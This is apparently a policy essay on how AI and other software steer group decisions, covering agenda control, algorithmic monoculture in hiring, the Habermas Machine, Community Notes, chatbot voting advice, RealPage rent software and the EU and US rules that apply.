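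Rules written for ranked results are hard to apply to answers that a chatbot composes. Suppose a voter asks about a pension reform. A conventional search engine finds ten articles and puts a critical one in seventh place. Fewer people will read it there, but a researcher can record its position and the voter can scroll down to it. If a chatbot retrieves the same ten articles but bases its answer on three others, the voter won't see the critical one. The answer may also leave out the main argument of an article it cites. An auditor would have to compare the answer with the retrieved articles, and repeat the question many times because the wording and the choice of sources can change between runs.

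Disclosure and choice also become harder to apply. Article 27's duty to disclose main parameters covers online platforms, which the DSA treats separately from search engines, so it does not clearly apply to ChatGPT. Article 38 covers very large search engines that use recommender systems. OpenAI could offer users the choice of a version that ignores stored information about them. But someone who types "I'm 15 and want to lose five kilos" has put personal data in the question, and an answer that ignored her age would be worse. The sentences in an answer also have no obvious neutral order, unlike a list that can be sorted by date or popularity without profiling.

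The duties to assess and reduce risk fit better because they concern effects rather than a particular format. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, including how this affects publishers' visibility. The law lists media pluralism among the rights that a company must consider. Publishers also have a commercial interest in the findings, as research cited by one of their trade bodies found that chatbots send them 95.7% fewer clicks than traditional search.

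Deciding when to assess generative AI systems will be difficult. Slaughter and May observe that these systems change rapidly through model updates and new features, and that there is little guidance on how to assess them. OpenAI could treat each new model as a minor update, skip the assessment before launch and wait for the yearly one, by which time the model might be obsolete. A workable threshold would be based on changes in the model's behaviour. OpenAI could ask each new version a fixed set of questions about elections, health and self-harm, and carry out a full assessment if the answers or their sources changed by more than an agreed amount.

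The largest uncertainty is whether the DSA's strictest duties apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the designation does not appear to separate the product's functions, and that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, the duties could cover an answer about depression that cites three websites but not one that the model generated from its training alone, even though a teenager might not notice the difference.

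## How steering a group's choice differs from advising one person

A user who dislikes a feed or a chatbot's answer can ignore it. When software helps a group choose, members can't ignore the result as easily, because they all share one outcome. This outcome, called a collective choice, may come from voting, discussion or many separate decisions that add up, as when thousands of drivers pick their routes.

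Steering a group's choice means selecting the options, their order, their wording or their audience in a way that makes some outcomes more likely. The selection counts as steering only if someone made it for that effect, or kept it after learning of the effect. Otherwise the definition would cover anything that sways a group, including a misprint on a ballot paper.

Informing gives people facts or arguments that they can use for or against any option. A briefing that sets out what a swimming pool and a library would each cost informs a council. If the writer wants the library and leaves out its running costs, the briefing steers the council. The boundary is harder to find with language models, because a conversation can change someone's mind by explaining well or by explaining selectively. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polling, in which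 a sample of citizens gives its views after balanced briefings and discussion, as the standard for telling beneficial influence from harmful. The paper reports a randomised experiment that tried this approach with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals. A chatbot that moves people towards the views they would reach by deliberating is probably informing them, although the organisers of a poll also choose what goes into the briefings.

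Aggregating votes means applying a counting rule to whatever votes come in. Suppose four of a committee's nine members rank the options A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. A wins if the rule picks the option with the most first choices, but B wins by five votes to four if the top two go to a run-off. A secretary who reads the votes before picking the rule is therefore steering the committee's choice. If the committee had settled on its rule before anyone knew the votes, it would only have been aggregating them.

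Software can also change a group's choice without anyone planning it. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. In each of three rounds, a group discussed three charities in writing for five minutes. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, a language model facilitated some of the discussions, either by summarising them or by stepping in when it detected a problem such as missing reasons. The share for the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising version, and 5.5 points lower with the version that stepped in, than in discussions without a facilitator. Nobody had designed either version to do this. The transcripts suggest that the model restated unusual proposals in a tidy form, giving them more weight.

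Measured agreement did not change significantly, so a test of whether the tool helped groups agree would have missed the shift. A satisfaction survey would have missed it too, because participants preferred having a facilitator. The analysis was exploratory, but both results would remain significant after a strict correction for the 18 comparisons (nine charities and two versions). The setting may have exaggerated the effect, because a group had more say over the donations if its members agreed, which gave them a reason to settle on any figure the model repeated. By the definition above, the shift was a side effect, and it would become steering if a provider learned of it and left it in place.

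### A route planner, a summary and a consensus statement

A route-planning app that tells each driver the fastest way home gives individual advice. If so many drivers follow it that a quiet street fills with traffic, the traffic is a side effect. It may no longer be just a side effect if residents complain and the company decides to do nothing. The app is clearly steering the group if it sends every third driver along a slower road to prevent a jam. Those drivers lose a few minutes for everyone else's benefit, and the app may not tell them.

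A summary of public comments is harder to classify. Suppose a transport ministry receives 10,000 comments on a plan for bus lanes, and 6,000 of them are copies of one campaign letter. A language model that orders points by the number of comments will put the campaign first, while one that counts each distinct argument once will put it level with an objection that three people made. Both rules are defensible, so a summary is neutral only if the ministry chose its rule before knowing which side would benefit, and applied it to both sides. Such a summary informs the minister, but it can still shift the decision, as the charity experiment suggests, so the ministry would do well to generate a second summary under the other rule and compare the two.

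A system that drafts a consensus statement is designed to steer the group, because it looks for wording that makes agreement more likely. It also chooses between possible agreements. If 70% of a group would sign a statement supporting higher bus fares, and 70% would sign one supporting higher parking charges, the group's views do not determine which statement the system should offer first. Steering is not wrong in itself, and the group may welcome the help, but someone must be accountable for that choice.

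### Agenda control

Whoever sets the order of a series of votes can sometimes decide the result without changing any voter's preferences. Suppose a three-member council must choose between a playground (A), a library (B) and a car park (C). Ann ranks them A > B > C, Ben ranks them B > C > A, and Carla ranks them C > A > B. Ann and Carla prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins if everyone votes honestly.

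| Enters last | First vote | Final vote | Winner if members vote honestly | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B | A | C |
| B | C beats A | B beats C | B | A |
| C | A beats B | C beats A | C | B |

The last column shows what happens when members anticipate the final vote. If A enters last, Ben can see that A will win the final vote if B wins the first. He likes A least, so he votes for C, and C wins. The chair can still make any option win by changing the order in which the options enter, even though members vote freely and their votes count equally.

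McKelvey (1976) showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that the problem extends beyond a perfect circle of three voters. As Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, when policies differ in two or more respects, such as how much to spend and where, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other unless some policy is unbeaten, which is very unlikely. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can therefore reach any outcome she likes, as long as members vote for what they prefer at each step. McKelvey extended the result to a much wider range of preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), and noted that an agenda can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some alternative.

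Real chairs have less power than this. Feld and colleagues point out that legislatures in the British and American tradition normally vote on the status quo last, so nothing can pass unless a majority prefers it to the status quo. They also show that moving from a central policy to an extreme one usually takes too many votes to be practical.

The chair regains some of the power if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that she then gets her favourite policy even when voters look ahead. There must be enough rounds, and for every other policy there must be an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. In the standard model, the second condition is almost certain to hold when policies differ in three or more respects, and it also holds when she can add payments to a proposal.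 Her power depends on a deadline, since earlier research found that negotiations with no end date severely constrain the chair.

Software could meet these conditions more easily than a human chair. It can estimate what each member wants from past votes and comments, and it can choose each question based on the previous answers. Even without such help, agendas seem to matter in real groups. Plott and Levine describe a case in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They belonged to a large flying club that had to decide at a single meeting which aircraft to own. A few hundred possible fleets were still under discussion, and the two authors had a chance to shape the agenda. Their experiments indicated that the club's decision was not accidental.

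### Coordinated advice

An adviser can also choose a group's outcome when nobody votes. Suppose a town has 70 clothes shops and 30 restaurants, and each stays open late on either Thursday or Friday. A clothes shop takes £300 if every business chooses Thursday and £200 if every business chooses Friday. For a restaurant, the figures are reversed. If only some of the others open on the same night, takings fall in proportion.

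Two outcomes are stable, because no business would gain by switching alone if everyone opened on Thursday or if everyone opened on Friday. Suppose all the owners trust the same forecasting app. If it predicts a busy Friday, a clothes shop expects to take £200 on Friday and nothing on Thursday, so it opens on Friday, although it would have preferred everyone to choose Thursday. The other owners also open on Friday, and the forecast comes true. A forecast of a busy Thursday would have come true as well, and the town would have taken £27,000 instead of £23,000.

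Testing the two forecasts for accuracy cannot show which one the app should give, and any owner who checks the advice will find it sound. The app can steer the group because nearly everyone uses it. A clothes shop does better by opening on Friday only if more than 60% of the other businesses are open then, and a restaurant only if more than 40% are. If a third of the businesses used the app and the rest opened on Thursday, "open on Friday" would be bad advice, and the app's users would soon notice.

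### Shared error

Separate institutions that use the same system can produce a collective outcome that none of them chose. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who applies to all five has a 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, chance of being rejected by all of them. If the employers share one system that scores the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 20%. Among 10,000 such applicants, about 3 would be rejected everywhere in the first case and 2,000 in the second. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so no employer could discover the difference by testing its own results.

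Sharing a system can hurt the employers too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with a more accurate system that its rival can also use. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the system can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

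An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of the same three applicants, only one of whom is really good. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, and the system does so 70% of the time. Otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third, and the order of the other two is random. If both firms rely on their own recruiters, one of them hires her 88% of the time. If both use the system, the figure is 85%, because both miss her whenever the system ranks her last. But neither firm would gain by being the only one to give up the system, since its own chance of hiring her would fall from 42.5% to 40.5%.

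*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4.2 million applications that one supplier, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 by scoring how applicants played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from pymetrics for any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. The paper also reanalyses an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where no single supplier did the screening. In that study, applicants failed at every firm they applied to about as often as they would if the firms' decisions were independent.

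The overlap in rejections at pymetrics was far from total. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The data show shared rejections but can't establish shared errors, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

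Employers may avoid much of the problem of applicants being rejected everywhere by choosing different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in simulated hiring that the number of applicants rejected by every firm rose when all the firms used models from the same company, or all used the newest models, but the increase was fairly small compared with the effect of all using the same model. Different models can still share biases, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that these biases lead to unequal rates of exclusion from every employer.

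Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think critics have exaggerated the danger. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one whether or not the employers share a system, and the runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next. They are more concerned about the loss of independent information, but suggest that combining several systems into one could prevent it, if practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

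The point about a fixed number of jobs is persuasive for employment but does not apply everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing a system excludes more people if each firm takes everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Lenders and insurers work roughly this way, so one shared error could leave a creditworthy person unable to borrow from any lender, while the money goes unlent.

### The argument for authority over the procedure

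These examples support an argument that the usual ways of overseeing advice are not enough when a system steers a group:

1. Oversight of an adviser relies on someone who can compare the advice with their own aims and refuse it.
2. No member of a group can refuse the group's outcome alone.
3. People can learn the group's aims only through a procedure, such as a vote or a discussion, and the system shapes that procedure.
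4. Tests of accuracy and review by individuals therefore cannot establish that the group should accept the outcome.
5. So someone must hold authority over the system's objective and over the procedure.

A caseworker can check a score against the claimant's file and overrule it. A single participant has less power over a group's choice. Ann cannot overrule the council when the playground loses, and a clothes shop that refuses to open on Friday just loses £200.

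The claim that a group's aims depend on the procedure is easier to dispute. If nine in ten members want the library, any sensible procedure will reveal this, and an outsider could tell that a system that led to the car park had failed. The claim is fully true only in cases like the council's circle, where what the council wants depends entirely on the order of the votes. Many real choices lie between these cases, and the procedure probably matters more when the group is more evenly divided.

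The conclusion also assumes that someone should answer for the choice of procedure. The council could instead draw the order of votes by lot, giving each option an equal chance. That may often be a good solution, but someone still has to decide to hold the lottery and choose which options to include. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* about AI systems that shape what a whole society knows. They argue that these systems make people's knowledge interdependent in new ways, which calls for a fundamental change in how to evaluate and govern AI.

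### Objections and replies

Ballots, polls and committee chairs also steer a group's choice. Every ballot paper lists someone first, and every pollster chooses how to word the questions. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy report a laboratory experiment in which chairs arranged the order of votes in their own favour and other members punished them only weakly. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob report that the person who designs a committee's procedures can move its decisions towards their own preferences while participants think the process is fair.

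These results support having rules for human steering as well, more than they support exempting software from special rules. Many bodies already have some for people, such as rotating the names on ballots or letting members propose amendments. Software can also steer thousands of groups at once and word the same proposal differently for each member, which few chairs could manage.

A second difficulty is that purpose is hard to prove, and a feed may steer people more than a tool built to steer them. X's algorithm moved some users' political opinions, but a company in such a case can say it was only trying to hold people's attention. A rule based on intent alone would be easy to evade. A regulator could instead consider what the company knew. Once a test had shown that a system moved a group's choices by five points, the company would have to remove the effect or defend it. This would work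 only if companies had to test, since they would otherwise have a reason not to. Even then, a test could show only that two versions produce different outcomes, not which is right, because no order or wording is neutral.

Public control of a tool's objectives may also help whoever is in power. A ministry that sets a consultation tool's objective might choose "social cohesion" and use it to bury criticism of itself. The worry is realistic, since China requires recommender systems to promote mainstream values. Leaving the objective to a private provider does not remove the risk, because the provider may want the ministry's next contract.

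Dividing the power helps more. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that people with different political affiliations should verify claims about AI systems. It also proposes that AI companies, governments and opposition parties get access to powerful systems at similar times, so that they can check one another. But such safeguards would be weak in a country whose government already controls the courts and the press. In such a country, and perhaps in national elections anywhere, it would be safer not to use a steering system at all.

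### Six requirements for a system that steers

A group that uses such a system needs to state the system's objective. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the town's app chose Friday to help restaurants, to raise total takings, or by accident. The objective also has to be specific enough that people can tell when the system has failed to meet it. "Find the proposal that most members can accept" is specific enough, but "improve the discussion" is too vague.

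The group also needs someone with the authority to set the objective. For a council, this would be its elected members, not the supplier or the officials who favour one option. A vote on the objective also needs an agenda, so the rules for that vote should be in place before anyone knows which projects are competing.

To treat participants equally, the system should offer everyone the same options, either in the same order or in randomly chosen orders. It should also not tell one participant that a new library would be cheap and another that it would be expensive. Forethought similarly proposes that AI in general should not systematically make directly contradictory statements to different audiences. The system can still offer translations and large print as long as they do not favour an option.

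Rival systems let a group see how much of a result comes from the software. If two tools summarise the same comments but identify different main objections, members know to read the comments themselves. Institutions that use different tools are also less likely to share errors. In a coordination problem, however, conflicting advice can do harm. If one app recommended Thursday to half the town's businesses and another recommended Friday to the rest, none would take more than about £150, less than any would earn in either stable outcome. The owners should compare the apps beforehand and then all follow the same one.

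The group needs a record of the alternatives the system did not show, because members cannot object to losing an option they never saw. The record should list the proposals the system left out, the rule it used to exclude them, and any other orders or wordings it considered. Where there are hundreds of possibilities, as in the flying club, the record could describe them by type, with the full list available to anyone who asks.

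Finally, the losing side needs a way to contest the result. It has the strongest motive to examine the record, and it needs time to do so and a body that can order a new vote. A complaint should have to show that someone broke the agreed procedure, or that another equally reasonable order or wording would have changed the outcome. Having lost cannot be enough, and neither can showing that a majority prefers something else, since in the council's circle that is true of every possible result. If the complaint is about order or wording, a new vote may only replace one arbitrary result with another, so members should first learn how much the order matters and then decide whether to keep the result, vote again or draw lots.

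## Rules for systems built to steer collective choices

Software already steers groups in at least four ways. Deliberation tools draft statements for people who disagree, X's Community Notes promotes corrections that opposing camps accept, chatbots advise and persuade voters, and pricing programs recommend rents to competing landlords. Only some of the makers say they are trying to influence a group, and several laws apply only to products with that stated purpose.

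### The Habermas Machine and its successors

The Habermas Machine is an experimental system from Google DeepMind that looks for wording a divided group will endorse. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of how people reach agreement by talking. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
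2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
5. Members write critiques of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and members vote again.

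The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The system chooses among its own drafts through a simulated election, with predictions as the votes. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that this election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

The system uses a voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft wins if it would beat each of the others in a straight vote. The method has further steps for resolving a cycle. Other voting rules are possible. Suppose the second model predicts how five people would rate three drafts from 0 to 10.

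| Draft | Predicted ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote at 16 in all elections | 8, 8, 8, 1, 1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Vote at 16 in local elections only | 7, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Keep the age at 18 and teach politics at school | 4, 4, 4, 6, 9 | 5.4 | 4 |

The Schulze method selects the first draft, because three of the five people prefer it to either alternative. A rule that maximises the average rating selects local elections only, and one that protects the least satisfied person selects the lessons. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version of the system. Tessler and colleagues see some advantage in rankings, since people can't gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. But no rule is neutral, so someone has to choose one before the opinions come in.

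The main trial, from 2024, had 5,734 participants, according to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). A summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. That is a modest lead, but the system took seconds and the mediators took several minutes. Groups that used the system were also less divided afterwards, unlike groups that talked without a mediator. After the first round, the statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, but after the critiques they gave the minority more than its share.

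The trial's groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues warn that in a large group, a system that seeks endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether it had invented some of the opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining those statements within ten clusters of tables, and then combining the clusters' statements. People could inspect the statements at each stage. If every stage used a majority vote between two statements, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the result, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Whoever assigns the seats could therefore steer the outcome without changing the software.

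Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. The objection is strongest when people disagree about something important. For example, a council that reads "we all want a safe and lively high street" does not learn whether residents would accept a ban on cars.

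### Representatives, losers and Polis

Even with a fast mediator, people have to find time to take part. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested a public website where an AI agent deliberates for its user. The agent interviews the user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join discussions while the user is away, writing opinions and ranking statements. Users can correct anything the agent has written, and a weekly email asks them to check something the agent did.

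The agents wrote similar opinions, especially when they had not consulted their users. On a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum, opinions written without consulting users averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the size of this gap is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Opinions from agents with longer notes about their users were no less alike. This similarity suggests that the language models' own habits partly replaced the users' views, in which case the website could report a consensus that exists among the agents but not among the people.

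Low and colleagues compared ten methods of producing a final statement, using language models as judges. Statements closer to everyone's opinions tended to be less useful to someone drafting a policy. An institution that commissions such a tool therefore has to decide how much agreement it will give up for a statement it can act on.

A group can also settle a question without agreeing, if the losers accept the result. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 people on policies such as a higher minimum wage. An AI interviewer had recorded people's experiences, and some participants explored a display that placed each interviewee by predicted support for the policy and played clips of them speaking. Participants who used the display found the decisions more legitimate and trusted them more, although everyone saw decisions go against their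 own stated wishes. The display did not reliably make them more willing to engage with people on the other side.

The participants were online workers, and the decisions had no consequences for them, so losing a real decision might be harder to accept. An official could also use the same display to make people accept a bad decision. The display relied on predictions, and Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) found that similar predictions in *Agora*, a related teaching tool, matched interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time, which would misplace about 16 of its 90 interviewees.

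Polis, an older tool that governments and civic groups use for consultations, lets participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights the statements that divide the groups and those that all of them support. It does not write a compromise. Tessler and colleagues object that votes on separate statements don't capture people's reasons. The organisers also choose the question and can influence which statements people see. But if they publish the votes, anyone can recount them, which is impossible with a model's predictions of what people would have liked. A ministry with a stake in the answer would therefore be easier to trust if it used Polis.

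### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple average would let the larger camp decide, so X uses a formula that tries to separate a note's quality from its political appeal:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The general mean μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater's intercept i_u is that person's leniency, and the note's intercept i_n is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings. Their product raises the prediction if the two lean the same way and lowers it if they lean opposite ways. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives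 the basic rule as a note intercept above 0.4 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and the two camps have factors of 1 and −1. Note A has an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 0, so both camps rate it 0.8. Note B has an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.4. The first camp rates it 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the second rates it 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. If 90 of note B's 100 raters come from the first camp, its plain average is 0.82, slightly higher than note A's 0.8. But X displays only note A, because note B's intercept is too low.

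The software estimates these values by finding those that best fit the ratings, while penalising large ones. It penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared viewpoints as far as it can. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refitted the model with two scales of viewpoint instead of one and found that the intercept still separated published notes from rejected ones, as the rule intends.

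Notes seem to limit the spread of the posts they correct. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, reports fewer reposts and more deletions. It also cites a finding that notes took 24 hours on average to appear, by which time many people had seen the post. Notes probably don't reduce later misleading posts by the same users. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They found no overall change in how much people posted or how often they misled. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading posted 10.2% more afterwards. This preprint compared corrected posts with similar ones whose notes X never displayed, so unmeasured differences could explain some of the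 result.

Agreement can also break down once a note is public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 437,396 notes written up to mid-2024. X displayed 10% of them and later withdrew 30.2% of those. Once a note appeared, people who usually agreed with its author tended to rate it higher, and people who usually disagreed tended to rate it lower. Some of those who disagreed may have spotted real faults, but the pattern looks more like two sides mobilising.

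An organised minority could exploit this. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful. X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the outcome, but above that share the bad raters changed the outcome, so the filter no longer caught them. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the model also treats new raters as politically neutral until it has more data on them. Since the method gives most credit to notes that neutral or opposed people like, a manipulator has good reason to use new accounts. The simulations show that the published algorithm would allow this kind of manipulation, not that anyone has done it on this scale.

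X controls the objective, including the thresholds, and could change them at any time. Because X publishes the code and the ratings, outsiders could at least measure these faults. Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm, but neither Meta nor TikTok gave access to its data or algorithms, so Truong and colleagues could study only X's version. On those platforms, outsiders have to rely on what the company says about how much agreement a note needs.

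### Chatbots that advise and persuade voters

Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match voters' answers to party positions. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for the alliance.

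The chatbots were apparently trying to find the party closest to the user, and their advice was wrong by that standard. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, several parties hardly ever appeared even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. In a survey it reports, about one in ten Dutch people said they were likely to ask AI for election advice. If a fifth of them followed bad advice, 2% of the vote would go to the wrong parties, or three of the 150 seats in parliament.

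The skew seems to have been unintentional. The Jakarta Post (2025) reports that the authority blamed the way chatbots work and said that they were not deliberately biased. The skew was therefore a side effect at first, but it became steering if a provider saw the results and did not fix the fault. The four systems have surely changed since 2025, so the figures may not describe today's chatbots. The same test is easy to repeat before every election.

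A chatbot can influence people more when someone sets it up to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experts included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts could choose their issues, prepare in advance, practise for hours and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

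The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. But a chatbot that persuades with facts may still choose only the ones that suit its client. The conversations were also written, which suits an AI better than a canvasser used to talking on doorsteps, and giving to a children's charity is an easier request than switching parties. Still, a campaign could hold thousands of such conversations at once, each with a different selection of facts, and no opponent would see them all.

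Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions sets its objective. In the Dutch test, that was the provider, which had probably never set an objective for voting advice. In a campaign, it would be a party or its consultants, and voters might not know that the chatbot was set up for a client.

### Rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who still formally set the rents themselves. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that landlords shared confidential data through the software and used its recommendations to avoid competing.

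In an invented example, two competing landlords own 100 flats each. At $1,500 a month, each lets 95 and takes $142,500. If both charge $1,650, each lets only 90 but takes $148,500. Either could then return to $1,500, fill all 100 flats and take $150,000, while the other would let 80 and take $132,000. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other, which pulls the rent back down. Software that recommended $1,650 to both and discouraged cuts could hold the higher rent. Tenants would each pay $150 more a month, and ten more flats would stand empty.

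Unlike the shops choosing an evening to stay open, these landlords do better by ignoring the advice if everyone else follows it. The features that keep them following it are therefore as important as the recommendation. Under a settlement announced on 24 November 2025, RealPage must remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align prices among competitors, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says the settlement also forbids the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

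Opinions of the RealPage settlement differ. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as before. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government was still defending the settlement to the court in May 2026. Landlords have also faced claims, and one of them, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

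Two states changed their laws in October 2025, after the lawsuit began and shortly before the settlement. New York's law targets landlords who use software with a "coordinating function", broadly meaning software that collects data from two or more owners, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. RealPage sued, arguing that the law restricts speech. California's law covers pricing algorithms in any industry when competitors use them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also forbids coercing a business into adopting a recommended price. New York's law is easier to enforce because it describes what the software does, so a prosecutor needn't show that the landlords agreed on anything, but it may also catch software that helps a small landlord set a sensible rent.

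### Laws that turn on purpose

Most of the rules on political influence depend on someone's intention. The AI Act's Annex III, point 8(b), classes a system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing" an election, a referendum or how people vote. A system's intended purpose is the one its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Point 8(b) excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III apply only from December 2027.

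A chatbot that a political party commissioned to win over voters would fall under point 8(b). The chatbots in the Dutch test probably would not, because their providers offer them as general assistants. A party that adapted a general chatbot for canvassing could become its provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties. Point 8(b) would not cover a council's use of the Habermas Machine to plan a park, or RealPage, because neither involves an election.

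Point 8(b) can also put stricter duties on the more careful product. The developer of an AI version of StemWijzer that publishes its method and treats parties equally might have to meet the high-risk duties, because helping people choose a party arguably influences their vote. A general chatbot that gives worse advice to far more people would have no such duties under that point.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so a provider cannot escape the ban just by denying that it intended the distortion. The ban applies only if the technique also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that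 overwhelms a voter with accurate but one-sided facts probably falls outside the ban. It is unclear how "purposefully" applies to a manipulative technique that a model learned in training without anyone intending it.

The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising, most of which took effect in October 2025, requires labels that identify the sponsor and restricts targeting with personal data. It covers messages from political actors and other messages that are "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law, whereas point 8(b) doesn't cover lawmaking. If a party paid a chatbot's provider to recommend it, the answer would be an advertisement, but an unpaid answer that favoured the party by accident would not, because nobody designed it to have that effect.

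In the United States, a presidential order of July 2025 set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order concerns developers' intent, so a model that leans one way because of its training data could comply. It also applies only to government purchases, and the executive, which has political views of its own, judges what counts as neutral.

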